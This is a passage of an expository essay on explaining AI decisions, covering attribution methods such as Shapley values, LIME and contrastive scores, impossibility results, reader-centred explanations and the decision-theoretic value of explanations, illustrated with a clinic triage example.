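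Even with sampling, computing attributions can take a long time. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) samples subsets of words to compare what influenced an LLM's answer with what influenced its explanation. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) report that this method takes more than four minutes per example. They relied mainly on LIME and a gradient method instead.

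### Similar wording and the same decision

Naudot and colleagues also ran a small experiment to see how much the shortcuts change the scores. They gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms from a public dataset, treating each symptom as a feature, and asked which disease the patient most likely had. They then measured how closely each shortcut's scores matched Shapley values computed with new replies. Across different numbers of symptoms, the match was steadiest for Shapley values with stored replies, less steady for a window of three, and least steady for leave-one-out.

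This is modest evidence. The experiment used one model, mostly with a setting that varied its replies only a little. The reference is also noisy because it uses new replies each time, so a second run of it might not have matched the first exactly.

The larger difficulty is that the value function measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the full prompt's reply. The scores therefore show which symptoms kept the reply similar, and those may not be the ones that kept the diagnosis the same. A reply could name the same disease but be less similar because it added a paragraph of caveats, or name a different disease but remain similar because the rest of the sentence was identical.

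*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a cruder measure that compares the words in the two replies and gives less weight to common ones. It could therefore rate "refer urgently" and "do not refer urgently" as similar, although they recommend opposite things. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033, compared with 0.019 when an LLM rated the words and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so noise could account for about half of TokenSHAP's result.

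TokenSHAP's scores also aren't quite Shapley values. The algorithm averages the similarity over the sampled subsets that contain a word, subtracts the average over those that don't, and rescales the results. This weights subsets equally, whereas Shapley's formula weights them by size. Game theorists call the equal-weight version, taken over all subsets, the Banzhaf value.

Shapley's formula and equal weights agree on the triage note because only two sentences matter. They differ when a model's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only if three sentences are all present. Shapley's formula then gives each sentence about 0.27, for a total of 0.8, while equal weights give each 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Rescaling the equal-weight scores can correct the total, but it hides that the original scores didn't satisfy efficiency.

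*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) states that it uses Banzhaf values and that these do not generally satisfy efficiency. Its value function is closer to a decision, because it is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular numerical answer. Its features are four fields of the prompt, so every score can be computed exactly from 16 subsets. A clinic could do much the same with a short form. If its supplier doesn't provide probabilities, the clinic could estimate them by running each prompt repeatedly and counting how often the model gives the answer.

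### Different models with the same scores

Even exact Shapley values for the right output leave out much of what a decision maker may want to know. In the triage example, adding the chest pain's score to the empty note's 0.1 suggests a probability of 0.5 for the chest pain alone, but the model's actual probability is 0.8. A different model, called the additive model here because each sentence contributes separately, could actually give 0.5. The glasses have no effect in either model.

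| Sentences present | Triage model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A (chest pain) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B (ECG) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

Suppose the software recommends an urgent referral at probabilities above 0.6. Both models recommend it for the full note. If the officer deletes the sentence about chest pain, the triage model still recommends it, at 0.8, but the additive model doesn't, at 0.5. An officer who doubts the chest pain needs to know whether the recommendation depends on it, and the Shapley values can't show her this because they are the same for both models. Leave-one-out scores differ, at 0.1 for each sentence in the triage model and 0.4 in the additive one.

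Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result of this kind. They consider someone who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature varies around its actual value, and who sees only the attribution. The attribution method must meet two conditions:

- It is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output over some set of reference inputs.
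- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function.

Shapley values meet both conditions. So do integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

Now take two hypotheses about the model, for example that it ignores small changes in an applicant's income and that it responds to them. The person may use any rule she likes to choose between them from the scores. Sensitivity is the probability that she detects a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that she correctly reports none when there is none. For sufficiently flexible models, taking the worst case over all models that fit each hypothesis,

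specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The proof works because the scores depend on the reference inputs as well as on the model's behaviour near the real input. For any behaviour near the real input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by keeping the nearby behaviour fixed and changing the model's behaviour further away. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and its probability of approval is 0.3 at the reference income and 0.6 at this applicant's. Income's score is the difference, 0.3, even if earning slightly more would lower her probability of approval.

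This theorem limits the conclusions that someone can draw from the scores. Completeness and linearity can still coexist, as they do in Shapley values, among others. Other researchers sometimes misreport this. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that the two properties can't coexist.

A worst case might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These tests were about varying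 a feature around its actual value, not removing it altogether.

The theorem only partly applies to text. It assumes features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues write that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. A sentence that is either present or absent has only two values. If it is the only feature, its score is the effect of deleting it, so the theorem can't hold in that case. With several sentences, the additive model shows that the scores can still be insufficient to answer a simple question, but this result is weaker than the theorem.

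Text comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions when a feature can take many values. An ECG report, for example, might be normal, borderline, mildly abnormal or alarming.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, a ranking of them by overall importance can't have all three properties they want: faithfulness, stability and completeness. A faithful ranking matches the model's scores, and a stable one stays the same if someone retrains the model. A complete ranking, in their usage, puts one of every two features above the other.

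For the proof, suppose income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, so one training run produces a model that scores income higher and another produces a model that scores debt ratio higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second model.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features was ranked in the opposite order by more than a tenth of the models. Correlation alone doesn't cause this, since they found no such pairs in a set of real loans where one feature of each correlated pair was clearly more important. But in a simulation of a lender, the main reason for refusal given to 43% of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 retrained models supplied it.

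Their evidence on text is preliminary. They trained five copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify the tone of film reviews, and ranked words by attention weights, not Shapley values. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, and "not" and "bad" swapped places in two of the five copies.

Their solution is to average the scores over 25 or more retrained models and report ties where the order is unstable. This would help a researcher who wants to know which facts predict default in general. It is less suitable for someone judging one recommendation, because she needs an explanation of the model that made it. The same applies to the refused applicant, because Regulation B requires the factors actually considered. A reason that matches the model that made the decision is therefore accurate even if a retrained model would have produced a different one. Penda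 also couldn't use this method, because it couldn't retrain GPT-4o.

### Why methods disagree about the same model

Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same output of the same model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, on a credit-risk model. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them in a considerably different order. LIME's top feature, which recorded that the applicant owned their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

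Admoni and colleagues found that attribution methods disagree on LLMs too. For each of 10,880 questions, they ranked five written explanations by how well the words that influenced each explanation matched the words that influenced the answer. They measured influence once with LIME and once with integrated gradients. The two rankings had the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would agree just as much on average.

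According to Sarpong and Commey, such disagreements often come from five choices that the methods make differently:

- the value function, which determines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, which is the input that the method compares with the real one
- the path, which is the route from the reference to the real input along which some gradient methods add up their results
- the perturbation distribution, which determines which altered inputs the method tries and how much each counts
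- the conservation rule, which determines how some methods pass credit back through the layers of a neural network.

They show the effect of the reference with a model that multiplies two numbers, so the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1. Compared with the reference (0, 0), each number gets half the credit, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Compared with (1, 0), the second number gets all the credit, because only that one changed. Both attributions are correct, since each explains the change in output from its own reference.

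LIME and Shapley values can differ solely because they use different perturbation distributions. KernelSHAP fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, as LIME does, but weights the subsets of features so that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For this reason, averaging the two methods' rankings doesn't produce a more reliable one. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* calls the result "not the consensus of anything". Averaging over retrained models is different, because the method stays the same and only the model varies.

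### Testing the question the user has

Supporters of axioms can accept most of these objections. The axioms specify how to divide credit once someone has chosen a value function, but they were never meant to determine that choice. Whoever presents the scores can state the choice, as Sarpong and Commey ask in their checklist. On the officer's screen, a label reading "compared with a note that doesn't mention an ECG" could be enough. She would then know not to read the score as a prediction for a patient whose ECG was normal.

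Bilodeau and colleagues' more practical conclusion is to define the question first and then query the model directly. For continuous features, this can take many model evaluations. In one of their examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to catch more than 90% of cases without false alarms.

To answer the officer's question of whether the recommendation depends on the chest pain, the software can delete the sentence that mentions it and send the rest of the note 100 times. This takes about a tenth of the calls needed to compute Shapley values for ten sentences, even with only one reply per subset. If the true probability of the recommendation without that sentence is 0.5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.6 is two standard deviations away.

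The person deciding has to know what to ask, though, and may not know which sentence in a long note to suspect. Shapley values can suggest where to look first, but a sentence that scores zero can still affect the probability. The null-player axiom guarantees only that a sentence with no effect scores zero. If a note has two sentences, and one of them raises the probability by 0.2 on its own but lowers it by 0.2 when the other is present, that sentence's Shapley value is 0.

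The software could also try the most likely questions in advance. For a note of ten sentences, it would need to run the model on 11 versions, including the full note, to test deleting each sentence alone, and on 56 to test deleting every pair as well. On the triage note, only the tests of pairs would find a deletion that changes the recommendation.

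## The view that an explanation must make sense to its reader

Deleting each sentence and each pair of sentences in turn from a ten-sentence note gives 55 results, too many for an officer to read during a consultation. Some researchers therefore call an explanation good if its reader understands it and it answers her question.

The best-known case for this view draws on the social sciences. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although philosophers and psychologists had studied them for decades. He surveyed more than 250 of their publications and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect only a few of the causes, care more about causes than about probabilities, and explain things to each other in conversation. He also argued that showing someone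 the causes of an event isn't necessarily explaining it to them. By that standard, a list of scores still has to be turned into an explanation.

### Why this rather than that

Someone who asks why an event happened usually expected something else. Miller calls the event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. In his example, a person asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

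An ordinary attribution does not compare the model's prediction with a particular alternative, or foil. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give an example from GPT-2, an early language model, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods tend to give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word helps explain why the next one ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end in "-ing" too. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the scores highlighted "dog", and when they asked why it chose "barking" rather than "walking", the scores highlighted "stop".

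One of their methods is a contrastive version of leave-one-out. Like Chen and Guo's comparisons, it subtracts a feature's score for the foil from its score for the model's answer:

contrastive score(*i*) = [*p*(answer | full text) − *p*(answer | text without *i*)] − [*p*(foil | full text) − *p*(foil | text without *i*)]

Suppose a triage model has three options for a patient whose note has two sentences. One sentence describes pain spreading from the chest to the left arm, and the other mentions that it began an hour ago and hasn't eased. These probabilities are invented:

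| Note | Hospital now | Heart clinic next week | Treat as indigestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Without the arm sentence | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Without the timing sentence | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Deleting the timing sentence lowers the probability of "hospital now" by 0.50 and raises that of the heart clinic by 0.50, so its contrastive score for those two options is 1.00. The other scores follow in the same way:

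| Question | Arm sentence | Timing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Why hospital now? | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Why hospital now rather than the heart clinic next week? | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Why hospital now rather than indigestion treatment? | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An officer who was about to book the heart clinic should look again at the timing, and one who suspected indigestion should look at the arm pain. The plain scores are about equal for the sentences describing the timing and the pain, which helps neither officer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies a similar subtraction to the model's raw outputs and divides the gap between answer and foil among the words of the text.

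The evidence that contrast helps people is weaker than the example suggests. Yin and Neubig had ten graduate students in machine learning guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 63.1% with leave-one-out scores and 64.6% with the contrastive version of those scores. Yin and Neubig report that contrast made a significant difference, but each figure comes from 800 answers, so its standard error is about 1.7 points. The students' opinions differed much more than their accuracy did. They called the contrastive scores useful 65% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary scores.

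The software also needs the foil. People often leave it unstated, and Miller suggests that a system could then assume the normal case. In a clinic, the officer may have already typed her own plan into the record, which would be a better foil. Some contrasts need a second note. An officer may wonder why the model calls this patient urgent when it called the last patient with chest pain routine, or why its answer for the same patient has changed since this morning. Deleting sentences from the current note won't answer either question, but replacing this afternoon's ECG result with this morning's might answer the second.

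### A few causes, and a chance to ask again

Even a simple event has more causes than people want in an explanation. Miller mentions a psychologist's diagram of a fatal car accident, drawn from a story of a few paragraphs, that has over 20 events and 30 causes. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to complete a sentence about that accident beginning "if only", people tended to change whatever was abnormal. This was the route for those who read that the driver had taken an unusual way home, and the time for those who read that he had taken his normal route but left early.

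An attribution ranks features by the size of their effect, regardless of whether the reader already knows about them. Chest pain may get the highest score in every urgent referral for chest pain, even though the officer already knew about it. Miller adopts the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should be as informative as the listener needs and no more, and concludes that an explainer should leave out what the listener already knows. For a long note, this would mean showing the two or three influential sentences that the officer wouldn't have expected.

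That rule could help expose a bad model. If the patient's glasses had a high score, they would be the first thing to show her. But a designer could instead select the sentences that look like sensible reasons, and the glasses would not appear on the screen. Both designs produce short explanations, so brevity alone is a poor guide to whether the selection is good.

Readers don't always prefer less complete explanations. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether everything in them was correct) and completeness (whether they gave all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding of the recommender but required more effort. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them.

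In conversation, a listener can ask follow-up questions. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why a picture is a spider rather than a beetle, learns that the animal has eight legs rather than six, and then asks how the program counted them. The officer can't get answers to follow-up questions from a fixed set of highlights, but software could let the officer choose another foil, or could break a high-scoring sentence into phrases and score those. Miller also warns against explaining every decision, because users need fewer explanations as they learn how a system behaves, and unneeded ones distract them.

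### Words, phrases and groups

Scores for single words are hard to interpret because meaning often depends on several words together. Boyle and colleagues give the example of a long climb with a view that "made it worth it". A reader can make sense of a score for that phrase, but not of four separate scores for "made", "it", "worth" and "it". A word's score can even seem to contradict its meaning. In one classifier, "problems" counted towards a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write "no problems".

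Larger features can make the scores more accurate as well as easier to read. No list of three scores could predict the effect of every deletion from the triage note in the earlier sections, because the chest pain and the ECG overlap. If those two sentences are merged into one feature, it scores 0.8 and the glasses score 0, and these scores exactly predict the effect of every deletion that is still possible. But the officer can no longer see that either sentence alone would have been nearly enough.

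Software can choose the groups automatically. MExGen, for example, starts with large units such as paragraphs and splits only the one with the highest score. Boyle and colleagues object that this can miss important details elsewhere in the text. Their tool, CafGa, leaves the grouping to the user. Since people might keep regrouping until the result confirms what they already believed, CafGa also shows how the model's output changes as it deletes the highest-scoring groups.

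In the first of two evaluation phases, six people with machine-learning experience and four novices watched a video, then used CafGa to explain an LLM's answers on five kinds of task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices rated its ease of use 3.0 and the experienced participants 5.0. For helping them understand the LLM, the novices rated it 6.3 and the experienced participants 5.8. The novices evidently struggled with the tool but valued the result, though nobody tested what either group had understood.

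In the second phase, four people who work with AI compared some of these explanations with automatic ones. They saw ten sets of three explanations and chose the most helpful in each. They chose the one with hand-made groups 64% of the time, the one from MExGen 28% of the time, and the one from PartitionSHAP, another automatic method, 8% of the time. They chose hand-made groups most often, 75% of the time, for questions that require combining several facts, where a useful unit is often a clause.

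This is encouraging for developers. It is less informative about an officer at Penda, who is a novice by the study's definition, because the comparison included no novices. She also has no time to regroup each note by hand. A clinic could instead ask someone to define the groups once, for example by treating symptoms, test results and medical history as separate features on every form.

### Why "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review

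Better grouping doesn't help when readers recognize the word but can't tell why it got its score. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a simple classifier on 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that crowdworkers had made up. "Chicago" was one of the words that most strongly indicated a made-up review. Miller's survey had already described the problem with this kind of explanation, which is that people find a statistical regularity unsatisfying unless they also learn what causes it.

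Qu and colleagues gave LLMs 30 such words and asked what language patterns might explain them. For "Chicago", the LLMs suggested that deceptive reviews often mention prominent places and brands. For "husband" and "vacation", they suggested that deceptive reviewers use family roles to make up a plausible story. To check whether these patterns were real, the researchers had four LLMs classify the hotel reviews with and without the list of patterns. The LLMs were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate with the list.

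They also tried hotels in three other cities, where "Chicago" is of little use. A classifier that used only words was right 74.0% of the time, one that used only the patterns 71.7%, and one that used both 77.9%. The patterns therefore added something to the words, although they didn't beat them on accuracy. (They did on F1, a measure that balances missed fakes against false alarms.)

Eight people then judged reviews in a laboratory, where they could see the classifier's verdict. When they saw only highlighted words, all eight were confused and invented reasons that differed from person to person. When each word came with its pattern, they started to discuss how the review was written. Seven of them accepted some patterns and rejected others, so they weren't simply deferring to the explanations. Qu and colleagues also report an experiment with 220 people, in which those who received the patterns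 were significantly better at spotting deceptive reviews without a classifier's help than those who saw only the highlighted words.

The patterns evidently taught people something about deceptive reviews, but they are a less reliable guide to the classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and has no feature for brand promotion. If a genuine guest mentioned a walk along the Chicago River, a reader with the list would probably recognise a concrete local landmark, one of the patterns for genuine reviews. The classifier would count "river" as a sign of a genuine review and "Chicago" as a sign of a fake one. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not be faithful to the model. That is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to believe the classifier about a particular review, though it matters little to a shopper who has to judge reviews alone.

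### Explanations built from the reader's own reasons

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, took the reader's point of view further and used no attributions. They interviewed ten people, who thought aloud while judging whether product reviews were fake. The interviewees trusted plain wording and a balance of good and bad points, but distrusted contradictions, very long descriptions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt and had ChatGPT 5.0 classify reviews and explain its verdicts using them. They used a second prompt to have it rewrite each explanation for shoppers.

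They then recruited 166 people online to compare the text explanations with word highlights. Each participant saw six reviews, with both explanations of each, and answered questions on a five-point scale, coded from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (text much better). Cohen's *d* is the mean divided by the standard deviation, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large.

| Quality | Mean | Cohen's *d* |
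|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The statistical tests treated the 996 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied six. This exaggerates the precision of the results, but the preference is too strong to be caused by that error. In their comments, participants described the text as clear and logical. One found the highlights "quite difficult to follow", and another asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance. A few liked the highlights because they were quick to read, some thought the text too wordy, and several wanted a combination.

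A review of gym gloves shows why they liked the text explanation. The reviewer claims to have used the gloves for a couple of months and later complains of not having used them yet. The explanation pointed out this contradiction, which a reader can check in seconds. Highlights on single words can't show that two sentences conflict.

But the study doesn't show that the text was a better explanation of the same model, because the highlights came from a different classifier, which the text never described. The researchers designed the text to follow the reasoning of ordinary shoppers, not to reproduce ChatGPT's own decision process, so other shoppers could be expected to find it reasonable. In their second prompt, the researchers also requested a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and in the questionnaire they then asked participants how convincing it was and how much they trusted the system.

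The result for decision support rests on participants' own reports of whether an explanation had helped them make a better decision. The researchers didn't measure whether the decisions were better, and they leave decision accuracy to future work. The six reviews would have been a poor test of accuracy anyway, because ChatGPT had classified all of them correctly. A participant who always believed it would have made no mistakes, and there were no wrong verdicts for an explanation to help anyone catch.

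The questionnaire also did not separate the qualities well. After allowing for noise in individual questions, Naveed and colleagues estimated that satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and decision support at 0.96. Every pair that did not include mental effort correlated at 0.87 or more. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. If so, the high score for decision support is mostly further evidence that people liked the text.

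An explanation could, in principle, make a good impression on readers even if one of its reasons is bad. One of the six reviews, of an e-book, was a rambling plot summary that repeated the same sentence about a bar. The explanation text rightly called the review fake, but one of its reasons was that the review didn't mention the Kindle's screen or battery, which are irrelevant to a review of a novel. Naveed and colleagues report the ratings for all six reviews together, so their results don't show whether participants noticed the bad reason.

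Participants' comments convinced Naveed and colleagues that people want an explanation both to show how the system reached its verdict, which requires faithfulness, and to connect the verdict to evidence in the review that they can judge for themselves. They propose testing explanations for both. Their experiment tested neither directly, although the glove example suggests that text can connect a verdict to evidence well.

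### Turning scores into prose

A more cautious design keeps the attribution and uses an LLM only to write it up. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied this design in *From XAI to Stories*, using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. SHAP or LIME first scores the inputs to a model's forecast. SHAP might give +0.23 to last week's consumption, −0.15 to the time of year and +0.08 to the number of holidays. An LLM then explains to the householder that high use last week raised the forecast and the time of year lowered it.

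The researchers varied the forecasting model, the attribution method, the LLM and the prompt style, and generated 660 explanations. In some conditions the LLM received no attribution scores, only the forecast, the input values and figures on the forecasting model's past accuracy. Two LLMs, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, then graded every explanation from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

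Including the attribution made very little difference to the average grade, which was 4.28 with SHAP, 4.28 with LIME and 4.24 with neither. The only significant improvement was in relevance to experts, where attributions accounted for about 2% of the variation in grades and the choice of LLM accounted for 50%. Averaged over all four criteria, explanations by DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.66, those by GPT-4o 4.29 and those by Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, 3.90. Some of the explanations DeepSeek-R1 graded were its own, and LLM judges are known to favour text from models in their own family. This bias may have widened DeepSeek-R1's lead, but it can't explain why attributions mattered so little.

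Common knowledge probably explains some of that. Lukassen and colleagues chose household electricity partly because LLMs have already learned that people use more of it in winter. An LLM can therefore write a sensible account of a high January forecast without any information about how the forecasting model works. Likewise, for a triage note, a capable LLM can explain why chest pain deserves an urgent referral, whatever the triage model used.

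The accuracy grade measured whether an explanation correctly reported the information the LLM had received, so it doesn't show whether the explanation was true to the forecasting model. Explanations written without attributions couldn't misreport them, and they averaged 4.49 for accuracy, close to the 4.53 for those written from SHAP scores. A reader who saw only the grades might conclude that both kinds were about equally true to the model, even though those written without attributions contained no measurement of it.

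These results come from numerical data and automatic judges, so human readers of explanations about text might respond differently, but they may not be much harder to please. In an experiment Miller describes, many people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms by a single disease even when the figures they had been given made a combination of diseases more likely. He also raises the possibility that a less likely but more convincing explanation could be better if the aim is to get someone to act. That aim is risky when the decision maker may have been given a wrong recommendation.

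Ratings can still show whether people find an explanation clear. To test whether the ratings also depend on the model, researchers could give the LLM that writes the explanations the wrong attribution, such as one from a different patient's note, and see whether the ratings fall. They could also include a model with a known fault, such as a triage model that refers patients because they wear glasses. An accurate explanation would give the glasses as the main reason, and readers might well rate it the least sensible in the study.

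## The view that an explanation must improve the decision

An explanation with poor ratings can still be worth showing if it leads the officer to re-examine the patient and cancel a needless referral. Some researchers therefore set ratings aside and call an explanation good if people make better decisions with it than without it.

### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express this view in terms of decision theory. A decision problem has a state of the world that the decision maker doesn't know, a prior probability for each possible state, a set of actions, and a utility, a number for how good each action is in each state. In their example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy that finds disease has a utility of 1, a needless biopsy has a utility of 0,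 and not ordering one has a fixed utility in between, say 0.5. Ordering the biopsy is then the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5.

The worth of an explanation is the difference it makes to expected utility:

value = E[*u*(*a*₁, *s*)] − E[*u*(*a*₀, *s*)]

Here *s* is the state, *a*₁ is the action people take with the explanation, *a*₀ is the action they take without it, and E is the average over cases. An explanation that raises the physician's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 has no value for that patient, however much the physician learns from it, because she would have ordered the biopsy anyway.

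Suppose a triage model makes recommendations for 100 patients, each of whom either needs an urgent referral or doesn't. It is right about 80 and wrong about 20. The clinic tries two explanations. One is a fluent written argument for whatever the model recommends. The other is a guideline check, which shows the relevant rule from the clinic's guideline next to the finding in the note that it applies to. These numbers are invented:

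| | No explanation | Written argument | Guideline check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 82 | 80 |
| Total harm, if accepting a wrong recommendation is 5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one | 70 | 74 | 36 |

The written argument raises acceptance by 20 percentage points whether the model is right or wrong. It produces the most correct decisions because the model is usually right, so almost anything that makes officers agree with it will raise their accuracy. With the unequal harms in the last row, however, the argument has a value of −0.04 per patient, compared with 0.34 for the guideline check. The argument has zero value when accepting a wrong recommendation is exactly four times as harmful as rejecting a right one. We therefore have to settle how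 bad each kind of mistake is before we can say which explanation is better, or whether the argument helps at all.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that a perfectly rational decision maker who sees the model's whole input and its recommendation gains nothing from an explanation. The software computes the explanation from those two things, so it can't add any information about the patient. The proof assumes that the decision maker also knows how likely each outcome is for every possible note, which no officer does. An attribution can therefore help only by making up for the limits of a real reader, who may be short of time or bad at weighing evidence. The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in information from elsewhere, such as the guideline in the example.

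The ideal decision maker is still a useful benchmark. Before testing an explanation, researchers can estimate the most that the information in a case could improve decisions, and how much of that improvement people already achieve unaided. When Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalyzed an experiment on judging the tone of product reviews, they found that the highlights added almost no information that people had not already used in their own decisions, which would explain why accuracy barely changed.

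### Relying on the model too much or too little

Reliance is usually defined as appropriate when people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. With the written argument in the table, officers overrely on 14 recommendations and underrely on 4.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this definition of appropriate reliance depends on hindsight. They imagine two loan applications with identical recorded details. The model recommends approving both, and later one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who approved both would have relied on the model appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she could not have told them apart. They prefer to call reliance appropriate if the person follows her own judgment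 or the model's, whichever is more likely to be right given what she knows at the time.

A person and a model achieve complementary performance when they decide better together than either does alone. This describes their results, not how the person relies on the model, and Fok and Weld show how far the two can diverge. They imagine a model that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let anyone see when it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the model's correct answers and solves the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, does the same and reaches only 55%, even though both rely on the model almost perfectly.

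Complementary performance also depends on the utility. In the table, the model alone would make 80 correct decisions. The guideline check results in the same number, so it doesn't achieve complementary performance by accuracy, but it does about a third as much harm as accepting every recommendation (36 against 100).

### Two ways to lose the benefit of advice

When a person with a model's advice does worse than she could have, she may be following the model too often or too rarely, or following it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to measure these two losses separately. Their method needs a record of what the person would have decided alone. The reliance level is how often she goes with the model when its advice differs from that decision.

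In another example with 100 patients, the officer's first judgement agrees with the model's for 60 of them, and both are right about 50 of those. They disagree about the other 40. In 20 of these, the note is in plain language, and the model is right 18 times. In the other 20, the note is full of local shorthand, and the model is right only 6 times. The officer follows the model in 15 disagreements of each kind, without noticing that it is less accurate on notes full of shorthand.

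| How the decision is made | Correct decisions, on average |
|---|---|
| Always the officer's first judgement | 66 |
| Always the model | 74 |
| The best choice for each kind of note | 82 |
| The best choice that still follows the model in 30 of the 40 disagreements | 78 |
| What the officer does | 72 |

Guo and colleagues call 74 the rational baseline, since it is the better of the two scores a person could get by always following the same adviser. The rational benchmark is 82, which comes from following the model on plain notes and the officer on notes with shorthand. This is a reliance level of 50%, while the officer's is 75%. Someone who followed the model as often as the officer does, but chose the cases as well as possible, would get 78. The officer makes 10 fewer correct decisions than the benchmark. Of these, 4 are reliance loss, from following the model too often, and 6 are discrimination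 loss, from not distinguishing the cases where the model does well from those where it does badly.

The two losses need different remedies. A general warning that the model makes mistakes might lower the officer's reliance level, but it would not reduce the discrimination loss. To reduce that loss, an explanation would have to look different when the model is likely to be wrong, for example by showing that the recommendation depended on an abbreviation.

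Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help, and found that discrimination loss was by far the larger of the two losses. The researchers who ran the experiment had suspected overreliance, and people did follow the model somewhat too often, but correcting that alone would have helped them very little. The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because no two questions are the same, and an estimate that treats every question as unique assumes the ideal decision maker knows exactly when the model was right. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this assumption.

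The benchmark can also show that an experiment could not have worked. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have improved on the model alone, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer, and that verifying must take her less effort than doing the task herself. In their example, the model's answer is that a maze has a way through, and its explanation is a drawing of the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but following one with a finger takes seconds, so the person can accept good answers quickly and concentrate on the mazes where the model went wrong. She can then do better than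 the model even if it is less accurate than she is.

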